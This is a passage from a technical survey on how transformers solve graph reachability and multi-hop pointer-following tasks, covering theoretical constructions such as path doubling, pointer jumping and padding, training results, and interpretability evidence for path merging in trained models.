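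Padding can also replace unmasked attention, which the connectivity network needs and deployed language models lack. A causal transformer can imitate an unmasked one with ℓ layers if the input is followed by ℓ blocks of padding, each of the same length as the input. At each layer, every block attends to the previous block, which comes entirely before it. For the chain of eight vertices, with 585 tokens and 24 layers, this adds 14,040 tokens.

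Looping a block produces a different language model from stacking distinct layers. Le and colleagues describe a comparison between a model that applies a 12-layer block twice and one with 24 distinct layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text.

### Written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain of thought of logarithmically many tokens is not enough to take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of possible chains of c log₂ n tokens is

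$$V^{\,c\log_2 n}=n^{\,c\log_2 V},$$

which is polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore try every chain in parallel. For each one, it checks at every position whether the transformer would have written the next token, and it outputs the answer from the one chain that passes. For n = 1,024, ten tokens and a vocabulary of four, it has to try about a million chains.

This explains why log n loops are far more useful than log n written tokens. A loop passes on the vectors of all tokens, which in the connectivity network contain a table of n² answers. A polynomial-size circuit cannot try all 2^(n²) possible tables. A written token passes on only log₂ V bits. With a fixed vocabulary, naming a single vertex takes on the order of log n tokens, so a chain of log n tokens can mention only a constant number of vertices. The proof depends on the fixed vocabulary, because if a single token could name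 any of the n vertices, there would be about n^(log n) possible chains, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to try.

Polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens are enough for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, by writing a constant number of tokens per machine step. A token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the movements to get the current position, then uses binary search to find the latest token that wrote to that position. Each layer performs one step of the search, so depth grows with the logarithm of the running time. An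 earlier construction by Merrill and Sabharwal needs only fixed depth but assumes hard attention and logarithmic precision.

Chains of this length can solve problems that logarithmic depth probably cannot, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. Padded transformers that loop (log n)^d times, for any fixed d, cannot solve that problem unless NC = P, where NC is the union of the classes TC^d. For reachability, however, the chains are slow. On a graph of a thousand vertices, a search that writes down the vertices it visits needs up to a thousand forward passes, while the path-doubling network with padding needs one pass through 38 layers.

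### A search frontier in a vector

In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its last output vector back as the next input instead of choosing a word. One vector can then represent many vertices at once. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can solve directed reachability this way in D steps, where D is the graph's diameter.

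Each vertex has its own vector, perpendicular to all the others, so the width must be at least n. After c steps, the thought is a sum of the vectors of all vertices within c edges of the start. The first layer stores both ends of each edge at one token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edges that start at a vertex in the sum and adds their endpoints. The feedforward part then removes noise and makes the weights equal. This is breadth-first search, with all the vertices reached so far held in one vector. Zhu and colleagues compare their D steps with the best known bound of O(n²) steps for constant-depth transformers that write ordinary tokens. In their experiments, trained models also learned to encode several frontier vertices at once, although they were not explicitly trained to do so.

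Path doubling is still exponentially faster. On the chain of eight vertices, the thought needs seven steps to reach the end, whereas doubling needs three rounds. On a path of a million edges, the thought needs a million steps and doubling needs 20 rounds. Doubling is faster because it stores which vertices are reachable from every vertex, in a table of n² entries, whereas the thought stores only one row of n entries. To double its reach, the thought would need the same information for each vertex it already contains, but the edge tokens only ever store single edges.

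### Depth against width in training

Merrill and Sabharwal compared depth and width experimentally on the permutation task from the first section, not on graph connectivity. The permutations come from A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. The answer depends on a fixed chain of operations, with no branches to search. Fixed depth should fail on this task as well, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

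They trained on 100 million sequences. One series of models had width 512 and 6 to 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. With n for the length up to which the best model of each size stayed accurate, d for depth and w for width, the fits were

$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8,\qquad n=7.2\log_2 w-41.7.$$

The first formula has r² = 0.93 and the second has r² = 0.98. Doubling the width adds only about seven tokens. Both series include a model with 6 layers and width 512, for which each formula gives about 23 tokens.

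The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so 24 layers of width 512 have about as many weights as 6 layers of width 1,024. According to the fits, the deep model handles about 310 tokens and the wide one about 30. This is good evidence that depth is the better use of parameters for this task at these sizes.

The evidence that width must grow exponentially is much weaker. Merrill and Sabharwal take the second fit as support for their theorem on width, which is only that no fixed power of n is enough. The fit also uses just four widths, with fitted lengths from about 9 to 30 tokens. Over that range, a curve with n growing like w^0.6 stays within about three tokens of the fitted line, and such a curve would mean that polynomial width is enough. If the logarithmic fit held as far as 310 tokens, reaching that length by width alone would take more than 500 trillion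 coordinates.

The training also slightly favoured depth, because Merrill and Sabharwal kept the best model at each depth but ran eight models with 24 layers and only three at some other depths. According to their appendix, training directly on long sequences did not work, so they began with sequences of two permutations and repeatedly doubled the length.

### Softmax attention and low precision

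Hard attention and precision that grows with the input might seem to make the theory irrelevant to real models. Svete and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter for transformers with polynomial padding. Once each token has on the order of log N bits in total, the choice between softmax and hard attention makes no difference, and neither does additional width. Depth matters, and so does whether the number of bits per coordinate grows at all:

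| | Constant bits per coordinate | Order of log N bits or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | AC0 | TC0 |
| Order of log^d N loops, d ≥ 1 | AC^d | TC^d |

AC^d is TC^d without majority gates. Directed reachability is already in AC¹, so logarithmic depth suffices in either column. The softmax results let the weights, not just the sharpness of attention, depend on input length. They also assume fixed-point arithmetic and use its rounding as part of the computation, so they may not carry over to the floating-point numbers in real models.

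Brösamle and Eckstein work with floating-point rounding. They avoid the tiny score differences of Merrill and Sabharwal's network by writing positions in binary and keeping every stored value at −1, 0 or 1. The highest score then exceeds the next by at least 1/√d_k, where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. If β is this gap after scaling and n the number of tokens, softmax weights differ from hard attention by at most

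$$2n\,e^{-\beta}$$

in total. With a million tokens and d_k = 20, multiplying queries and keys by 9 is enough to bring this below 1/4, and the feedforward part can then round the result back to −1, 0 or 1. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens.

Their theorems cover regular languages and Turing machines but not connectivity in one forward pass. In their constructions, tokens that tie for the highest score all carry the same value, whereas the connectivity network has to distinguish an average of 1/n from 0. Adding each padding token's stored C value to its key would remove this difficulty. Midpoints that work would then outscore the rest, and the head would return 1 if there were any and 0 otherwise.

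Brösamle and Eckstein also trained models to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a depth-first search. A 6-layer model trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens often failed well before that length. Six layers were enough when the model could summarise its progress after every 512 tokens and continue from the summary alone. Without summaries, switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. Adding two layers let the model handle the longest searches, but it also increased the number of layer weights by a third.

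## Following a single chain of links in logarithmic depth

If every vertex of a graph has at most one outgoing edge, a transformer can implement pointer jumping almost exactly as it is done on linked lists.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky study this case with a string task called k-hop induction heads. It is named after induction heads, attention heads that interpretability researchers found in language models. An induction head finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next.

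### One hop and two hops by hand

Each position i in a string x points to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of its own token. Following k pointers gives

$$\mathrm{find}^1(i)=\max\{j\le i:\ x_{j-1}=x_i\},\qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i)=\mathrm{find}^1\bigl(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\bigr),$$

and the k-hop answer is the token at position findᵏ(i). If a token on the way has not occurred before, there is no answer. In the paper's example string, the pointers are:

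| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Pointer | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |

The last token is an a. The previous a is at position 6, so the pointer leads to position 7, and the one-hop answer is b. The b before position 7 is at position 4, so the next pointer leads to position 5, and the two-hop answer is c. No c appears before position 5, so there is no three-hop answer.

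Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky compare two hops to asking for the profession of John's mother when a text states separately that his mother is Helen and that Helen is a doctor.

### Replacing a pointer with its target's pointer

The theorem describes a causal transformer with one head per layer, constant width and ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. In layer 1, every token copies the token before it. In layer 2, every token attends to the most recent position whose copied token equals the current token, and stores that position as its pointer. In each further layer, every token attends to the position stored in its pointer and replaces its pointer with the one stored there. If all pointers cover r hops before such a layer, they cover 2r hops after it.

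The string abcabcabcabcabcabc illustrates the case k = 8. Every letter last occurred three positions earlier, so each pointer leads two positions back, and the chain from position 18 goes through 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 to 2.

| Layer | Token 18 attends to | What it copies | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 17 | the letter b | none |
| 2 | position 16 | the position number 16 | 1 |
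| 3 | position 16 | its pointer, 14 | 2 |
| 4 | position 14 | its pointer, 10 | 4 |
| 5 | position 10 | its pointer, 2 | 8 |

Position 2 holds a b, so the eight-hop answer is b. All other tokens update their pointers in the same layers, so position 10 already has a four-hop pointer when token 18 reads it.

When k is not a power of two, the proof adds a second pointer and builds k from its binary digits. The recursion for this case has a small error. For k = 3, the theorem allows three layers, but the pointers cover only one hop after layer 2, so the lookup in layer 3 reaches only two of the three hops. Adding one layer fixes this, for a total of ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers.

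The width can stay constant, with O(log N) bits per coordinate for a string of N tokens, because each token stores one or two pointers instead of a set of vertices. The construction also needs no padding. Every pointer leads backwards, so causal attention, the kind used in deployed language models, is enough.

The lookups still leave little margin for error. The proof places positions on a circle and scores them by the cosine of the angle between them, so the right position scores only about 20/N² higher than its neighbour, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a million tokens. If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, narrow transformers need at least logarithmic depth for this task too.

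### How far trained models reach

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained GPT-2-style models with 2 to 6 layers and between 0.4 and 4.8 million parameters. Each input was a number k from 0 to 16, which set the number of hops, followed by a random string of 99 letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter appearing twice in a row. The model had to answer at every position. Training ran on a laptop for 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step.

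In the series with width 128, each extra layer doubled the reach, from one hop with two layers to 16 hops, the largest number tested, with six. The paper describes this as an exact match with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops, but under that formula three layers would be enough for three hops and four layers for seven. The results fit the repaired count, under which L layers reach 2^(L−2) hops.

Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as one extra layer, but needed far more parameters. Five layers of width 256 have 4.0 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million for six layers of width 128.

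Transformers can exceed the limit of 2^(L−2) hops at these sizes. With four letters, a hop leads back three positions on average, so 16 hops span only about 48 positions, and a layer may resolve several hops from nearby tokens. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) also used four letters, with strings of 256 tokens, and got much further with few layers. The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing would score at least 25.

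| Model | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Two layers | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| Three layers | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| Six layers | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| One layer, looped six times | 99.9 | 99.5 |

Plain pointer jumping with three layers would cover only two hops. But results on this task vary between experiments. In *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model reached only 61 percent at 32 hops. That result comes from a single training run, on strings with the same length and alphabet size but from a different generator.

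The looped model did as well as the model with six separate layers, though it had about a sixth as many parameters. Pointer jumping suits looping because every layer after the second performs the same lookup.

### Attention patterns that match the pointers

To test whether their models had learned pointer jumping, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky compared each head's attention with the true pointers. For each j, they built a matrix with a 1 where each position's j-hop pointer leads and 0 elsewhere. They measured its normalised overlap with each head's attention matrix, averaged over ten strings. The overlap is 1 only if all the attention goes where the pointers lead.

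For the six-layer model on 16 hops, the clearest head in each layer compares with the construction as follows. The numbers are hops from the attending token.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | previous token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Trained model | previous token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The exception in layer 5 matters for the mechanism because reading a four-hop pointer from a token three hops away gives only seven hops, so another head in that layer presumably supplies the eighth. The four-layer model matched the construction on four hops, with heads at 1, 1 and 2 hops in layers 2 to 4. On 16 hops, where it got 61 percent of the tokens wrong, no head after layer 2 strongly matched any pointer.

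This is good evidence for pointer jumping, because the distances grow in the right order and the pattern disappears where the model fails. It is not proof, because the overlap shows only where heads attend, and no experiment altered a head to check whether the answer depended on it.

With little data, even a deep model may not learn to double. When trained on only 1,000 strings, the six-layer model followed three hops one at a time, using heads in layers 4, 5 and 6. With 3,000 strings, error rates were close to those from training on unlimited data.

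### Architectures that need one step per link

A recurrent network reads its input from left to right and carries a hidden state of fixed size. In the k-hop task, the chain runs the other way, from the end of the string towards the start. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky use a communication game to turn this mismatch into lower bounds. They split the string into k blocks, each containing one link of the chain, and give one block to each player. In every round, the players write short messages on a shared board in the order of the string, so the player with the first link writes last. Each round resolves only one link, unless the messages are long enough to describe a large part of a block.

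One layer of a recurrent network corresponds to one round, with the hidden state as the message. The other entries in the table follow similarly. As before, m, H and p are the width, the number of heads and the bits per coordinate.

| Architecture | Steps needed | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba | k layers | m = Ω(N/k⁶) |
| Attention approximated with r features per token, as in Performer | k layers | m·r·H·p = Ω(N/k⁶) |
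| Attention to w neighbours on each side and every g-th token, as in Longformer | k layers | (w + N/(gk))·m·H·p = Ω(N/k⁶) |
| One-layer transformer with a chain of thought | k written tokens | m·H·p = Ω(N/k⁶) |

These results don't rely on a conjecture, unlike the depth bounds for general transformers. But the factor k⁶ makes them weak at practical sizes. For a million tokens, N/k⁶ is about 1,400 when k = 3 and 1 when k = 10. The results show that the required resources grow quickly with N for a fixed k, but they don't rule out any particular model.

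At least one form of attention that takes less compute keeps the advantage. Liu and colleagues proved that their hash-bucket attention still solves the k-hop task in O(log k) layers with a width that grows more slowly than N.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that k heads are not enough for k + 1 hops in a single layer without a feedforward part or a chain of thought.

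### Why training needs short chains

On whether gradient descent can find the weights for a long chain, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove results in both directions. Their task alternates k permutations σ from the input with k hidden permutations π that the model has to learn:

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

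Each permutation rearranges N objects. The hidden permutations represent background knowledge, such as the fact that a quarterback plays football when the text says only that John is a quarterback. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute f by doubling.

The negative result concerns statistical-query learners, which have access only to approximate averages over the training distribution. Gradient descent roughly fits this description. Wang and colleagues prove that if every example is a full k-fold composition, such a learner needs either N^Ω(k) queries or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k). In practice, this means training data or computing time exponential in k, even though on the order of kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. Learning is hard because partial progress brings no measurable improvement. A model that has learned half of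 the hidden permutations still produces answers uncorrelated with the right ones, so the averages do not show which half is right.

Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can overcome this obstacle by training on shorter chains first, starting with one hop and then moving to 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k. This takes on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial but still about a billion for k = 16 and N = 5.

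Training on all these lengths at once also works, with the same bound. As long as a layer spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, its output gives the next layer no information, so the next layer's gradient is close to zero. The layers therefore learn in order even though the training data mix all the lengths.

The theorems assume much of the doubling scheme. They fix the value matrices in advance to the form the construction uses, and they give each layer its own readout, trained on the chain length that layer should cover. Gradient descent only has to find where each layer should attend and how to scale the readouts. The proofs also require k to be a power of two.

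A separate experiment trained a standard transformer with the Adam optimiser and without these aids. The model learned four-fold composition from 100,000 examples of one, two and four hops, but failed when all the examples had four hops. The models in Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's experiment were likewise trained on all chain lengths from 0 to 16.

No comparable theorem covers the doubling layers for branching graphs. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent can learn depth-first search, but only for a two-layer transformer with a fixed first layer, and two layers are too few for any doubling.

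### When training finds slower methods

Pointer jumping works because every link has its own token, so the model can extend all the pointers at the same time. If the facts are stored in the model's weights instead, no token represents an intermediate person in the chain until some layer has looked that person up. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 models on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions that chain two, three or four of these facts.

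Their models looked up the intermediate people in successive layers, and the depth they needed grew linearly with the number of hops. With 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, three hops took 10 times as many training questions as two hops, and four hops took 100 times as many. Most of this increase came from the number of possible combinations of relations. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, the amount of data needed for two hops was enough.

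Training on gradually longer chains considerably reduced the amount of data needed, whereas mixing in shorter chains from the start helped only modestly. Wang and colleagues' equal guarantees for the two methods therefore do not extend to this setting. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that looped models generally need a curriculum when facts are stored in their weights. Its curriculum adds a hop only once accuracy at the current length reaches 95 percent.

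Even when the prompt contains every link, a model may learn to follow them one at a time. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models the edges of a directed cycle of 16 vertices in random order and asked which vertex lies a given number of steps, up to 15, from a starting vertex. Training began with one-step walks and gradually added longer ones. A four-layer block looped eight times solved the task in all five training runs. A model with 32 separate layers failed in all five runs at the same learning rate, but succeeded in four at a lower rate. No model with a total depth of eight or less solved the task.

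Sesodia and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to identify the vertices along the route, using the vector just before the answer. In the looped model, the vertices appeared in order, a few layers apart. Replacing this vector with one from another starting point showed that the model uses these intermediate states for its answer.

Pure pointer jumping would skip most of the vertices on the route. The attention mask may explain the difference. These models are causal and the edges come in random order, so many edge tokens cannot attend to the next edge of the cycle. In the k-hop strings, by contrast, every token can take part in the doubling.

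## Path merging found inside trained models

A single pointer per token is not enough in a graph with branches, so the edge records in Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built network store sets of vertices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on branching graphs and reported finding such sets inside them. They call the method path merging. In each layer, a vertex's token expands its set by adding the set stored at another vertex already in it.

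### Finding the next vertex

The model receives a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and has to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. In the paper's example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the right answer is 3. The goal is always reachable, and the model has to find which of the start's outgoing edges leads there.

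Distance to the goal is a poor measure of difficulty, since a start vertex with only one outgoing edge leaves nothing to search. Saparov and colleagues use the lookahead instead:

$$L=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

Here P is the path from start to goal, and the S_i are the paths that leave the start in other directions and never meet P again. In the example, P is 8→3→6 and the only other path is 8→4→1, so the lookahead is 2. Without the edge 4→1, the lookahead would be 1, because a search could rule out vertex 4 after one step. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to leave only one possible next vertex.

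### Training graphs without shortcuts

Saparov and colleagues generated three kinds of graph. To make a naive graph, they arranged the vertices in a row, linked each to one to four earlier vertices (usually one), and shuffled the names. These graphs nearly always have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 practically never occur in those with 41 vertices. A star graph has several chains of equal length leading from the start, with the goal at the end of one.

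The balanced graphs are harder to construct. For a chosen lookahead L, Saparov and colleagues draw a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and add other chains of L or L + 1 edges, so that no branch ends early. This alone would leave the start as the only vertex without an incoming edge and give every other vertex exactly one. A model could exploit these patterns instead of searching. They therefore attach a chain that leads into the start and add more vertices, each with up to three incoming and three outgoing edges, which tend to connect to vertices that already have many edges. They also choose the lookahead uniformly, so long searches are as common in training as short ones.

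The transformer has six layers with one attention head each. It has no causal mask, because the edges come in random order and any token may need to attend to any other. The input of 128 tokens has room for 41 edges. Each token's vector contains a one-hot encoding of the vertex name and another of the position. The paper gives a hidden dimension of 16, presumably in addition to these encodings, which need at least 169 coordinates for 41 vertices and 128 positions.

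Saparov and colleagues trained each model on 883 million freshly generated examples. One model was trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20, the most that 41 vertices allow. It was at least 96 percent accurate at every lookahead and 99 percent accurate on naive graphs. The model trained on star graphs did almost as well on balanced graphs but was only 65 percent accurate on naive ones.

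The accuracy of the model trained on naive graphs fell from 93 percent at lookahead 4 to 26 percent at lookahead 5, about the same as choosing a branch at random. It rose again to around 50 percent from lookahead 14 onwards, but only because a graph with 41 vertices can hold at most two branches of that length. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trace a similar failure to a shortcut based on vertex degrees.

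### Recovering the algorithm from attention weights

To find out how the models search, Saparov and colleagues reconstruct the computation for one input at a time:

1. In the last layer, they set each attention weight of the final token first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4, they mark the weight as important. A drop of 0.4 makes the answer about 1.5 times less likely relative to any other answer.
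2. In earlier layers, they change every weight in the same way and mark those that noticeably affect the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
3. For each important weight, they replace one vertex name in the input with an unused name, or blank out one position, and check whether the match between query and key changes. This identifies the inputs on which the weight depends. They keep earlier attention weights fixed, so that the test isolates a single layer.
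4. Starting from the first layer, they assemble a computation graph. A step enters it only if the two tokens already hold the information on which the step depends, and the receiving token then holds the combined information of both. Finally, they delete all steps that do not lead to the output.

The procedure must raise weights as well as lower them because some heads attend to every token except one, and the exception carries the information. By the paper's formula, it needs a forward pass for each combination of layer, token pair and tested feature. With six layers, 128 tokens and 169 features, that is up to 17 million passes per input, which is feasible only for very small models.

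The paper illustrates path merging by showing how vertex 9 becomes reachable from vertex 1. If the route is the chain 1→2→…→9, the set at vertex 1 grows as follows.

| Layer | Merges with the set at | Set at vertex 1 afterwards | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no set yet; joins the ends of 1→2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | vertex 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | vertex 3 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 4 | vertex 5 | 1 to 9 | 8 |

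In layer 3, the token for vertex 1 already holds vertex 3, and the token for vertex 3 holds vertex 5. Attention copies the vertices held by vertex 3's token into vertex 1's token, which now holds vertex 5 too. The same layer also performs merges for all other vertices. The method also works backwards, with each token storing the vertices that can reach its own.

A head can find the token to copy from by matching a vertex name that both sets contain, or by using positions to find a vertex one step beyond its own set. Saparov and colleagues count both as merges.

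### How many answers the merges account for

The analysis covered 100 naive graphs and 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. An example counts as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken sequence of merges carries information from that vertex's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. The analysis also included a count of the maximal merges, meaning those that joined the largest sets available at that layer. Merging vertex 2 into vertex 1 is maximal if the token for vertex 2 holds {2, 3} and the token for vertex 1 holds {1, 2}, but not if the token for vertex 2 holds only {2}.

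Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, explained examples and maximal merges.

| Test graphs | Trained on balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Trained on balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Trained on naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 / 97 / 72 | 99 / 100 / 70 | 99 / 99 / 52 |
| Lookahead 1 | 100 / 99 / 75 | 100 / 76 / 69 | 99 / 100 / 18 |
| 3 | 100 / 94 / 69 | 100 / 97 / 65 | 99 / 99 / 49 |
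| 5 | 100 / 98 / 73 | 100 / 98 / 79 | 26 / 88 / 23 |
| 8 | 100 / 96 / 77 | 100 / 97 / 76 | 31 / 79 / 26 |
| 10 | 96 / 99 / 79 | 100 / 98 / 80 | 33 / 52 / 23 |
| 12 | 99 / 97 / 81 | 100 / 99 / 74 | 40 / 59 / 32 |
| 14 | 99 / 96 / 82 | 96 / 97 / 78 | 51 / 44 / 19 |
| 15 | 99 / 93 / 82 | 84 / 95 / 79 | 52 / 43 / 26 |
| 16 | 99 / 98 / 84 | 67 / 92 / 79 | 50 / 45 / 22 |
| 17 | 98 / 94 / 84 | 53 / 87 / 80 | 52 / 55 / 26 |
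| 19 | 98 / 92 / 86 | 50 / 84 / 78 | 52 / 67 / 32 |

In the model trained on all lookaheads, path merging explained 92 to 99 percent of examples at every lookahead. In a model with random weights, it explained 5 percent of examples on naive graphs and at lookahead 1, and none at higher lookaheads.

### Why the models stop short of full doubling

If every merge were maximal, the sets would double their reach in each layer, as in path doubling. The first layer joins the ends of each edge, so the other five could cover 2⁵ = 32 edges. Saparov and colleagues argue that training does not push the model to merge maximally, because it has more layers than it needs. To cover 20 edges in five merges, each merge needs to multiply the reach by only 1.82, and for 12 edges by only 1.64.

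They also use this to explain why the model trained to lookahead 12 generalised to 13 and 14 but no further. A model that had learned full doubling would have handled 20 as well. Accuracy was still 84 percent at lookahead 15, but fell close to 50 percent at 17.

The explanation is plausible, but the share of maximal merges gives it little support. At lookaheads up to 12, that share averages 75 percent in the model trained to 20 and 74 percent in the one trained to 12. At lookaheads 13 to 19, the averages are 83 and 79 percent. These differences are small, even though at lookahead 17 the first model is 98 percent accurate and the second is guessing. A single weak merge might break a long path without changing the average much. But the second model might also merge well enough and fail for another reason, such as never having had to handle such large sets in training.

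A five-layer model trained up to lookahead 16 would be a good test. It has only four merges, so each must double the path length to cover 16 edges. If surplus layers cause non-maximal merges, nearly all the merges that matter in this model should be maximal.

### How strict the test for merging is

The analysis can find a complete sequence of path merges even when the model gives the wrong answer. At lookahead 5, the model trained on naive graphs was right in 26 percent of cases, but path merging explained 88 percent. This means that roughly 62 percent of cases or more combined a complete sequence of merges with a wrong answer. For the model trained to lookahead 12, the figure is at least 34 percent at lookahead 17. In these cases, information about the path apparently reaches the final token but doesn't determine the output.

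The test finds no merges in the untrained model's random weights, but this is a weak control. A better control would be a trained model that searches in some other way. The test counts adding a single vertex as a merge, so it could also accept a model that follows one edge per layer.

Accuracy at long lookaheads rules out that slow method. Six layers of single steps would cover only about 12 edges, even if the model searched from the start and the goal at once, yet the model trained on all lookaheads was 97 percent accurate at a lookahead of 20. It must therefore join longer stretches in at least one layer. The high share of maximal merges suggests that it does so in most layers, so this share is better evidence for something close to doubling than the share of explained examples.

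Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other mechanisms alongside path merging. Their analysis discards every attention step that is neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex reachable from the start or the goal, so it cannot show what those steps contribute. At lookahead 1, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 answered every example correctly, but path merging explained only 76 percent of them. For the rest, either the analysis missed merges or the model used a different method, perhaps looking up a single edge.

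The interventions also change only one attention weight or one input feature at a time. Replacing a whole stored set with a different one and checking whether the answer changes to match would show much more directly that the model uses the sets.

### From these models to ordinary ones

The one-hot embeddings make path merging unusually easy because each vertex has its own coordinate, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, so members of a stored set do not interfere. In a language model, learned embeddings overlap, and a vertex name may consist of several tokens. Most language models also have a causal mask, which these models lack.

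Saparov and colleagues also trained decoder-only models with causal attention, learned embeddings and rotary position encodings, which are common in language models. In another experiment, they trained models on graphs written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". They found that training progressed similarly in both cases. However, models with similar training curves may still use different algorithms, and the detailed analysis covers only the models with one-hot embeddings.

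Larger graphs were harder to learn. With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of 14 training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the maximum graph size rose from 8 to 50 vertices. At 31 vertices, the amount of training needed had no clear relation to model size, across models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters. The model needed fewer layers when it could write out a depth-first search, but larger graphs remained difficult.

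Later studies have tested models' behaviour more than the mechanism behind it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained causal models to write out one arm of a star graph, from the centre to a given endpoint. Standard training failed even on graphs with nine vertices. During training, the model sees the correct earlier vertices, so it can find every vertex after the first step from the centre by looking up a single edge. Only that first step requires a search, so predicting it is the only training signal for learning to search.

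Hiding some of the earlier vertices made the task learnable on small graphs, because the model then also had to look several edges ahead at other points in the arm. Listing the edges of each arm in order had the same effect, which suggests that the causal mask causes part of the difficulty. Frydenlund attributes the success of Saparov and colleagues to features of their task that similarly divide it into easier parts, and their mixture of short and long lookaheads would fit this account. But most of Frydenlund's own models had at least as many layers as the arms had edges, so they could have followed one edge per layer.

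Rameshkumar, Saparov and colleagues raised the lookahead to 800 and tested language models that write out their reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99 percent on the hardest connectivity questions of an older benchmark, where the expected lookahead is below 2, but accuracy dropped abruptly at larger lookaheads. Since these models can spread a search over many forward passes, their scores are weak evidence about what happens in a single pass.

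### One tree level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a slower method in a model of similar depth. The model had six layers with one head each, causal attention and 1.2 million parameters. They gave it the edges of a random binary tree with 16 vertices, the root and a goal leaf, and trained it to write out the path from the root to that leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

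In the first layer, the second token of each edge copies the name of the first token, and the final token copies the goal. In each later layer, the final token climbs one level. An attention head finds the edge that ends at the vertex reached so far and copies the vertex where that edge starts. With six layers, the final token can climb five edges. If it reaches a child of the path's current vertex, that child is the next step.

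To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with the output it gives on a different tree that had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal. If the output encodes only that vertex, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 percent of its performance.

For longer paths, the model uses other tokens as workspace, such as commas and tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. At these tokens, it traces paths upward from other vertices at the same time. If the final token holds the path B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a workspace token holds A→E→B, the model can copy the second path to the final token in a single layer, extending the final token's path from B back to A.

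A linear classifier trained on the workspace tokens after layer 4 recovered the stored stretches with an F1 score of about 93 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues also swapped these tokens' contents with those from another tree. The model's answers did not change for paths of up to four edges, changed very little at five, and changed considerably for longer paths.

This late joining is a form of path merging, but unlike in Saparov and colleagues' models, the stretches first grow by one edge per layer and combine only near the end. The last two layers also contain a shortcut that favours children of the current vertex that are not leaves. This is often a good guess, because the goal lies further down than those children whenever more than one step remains.

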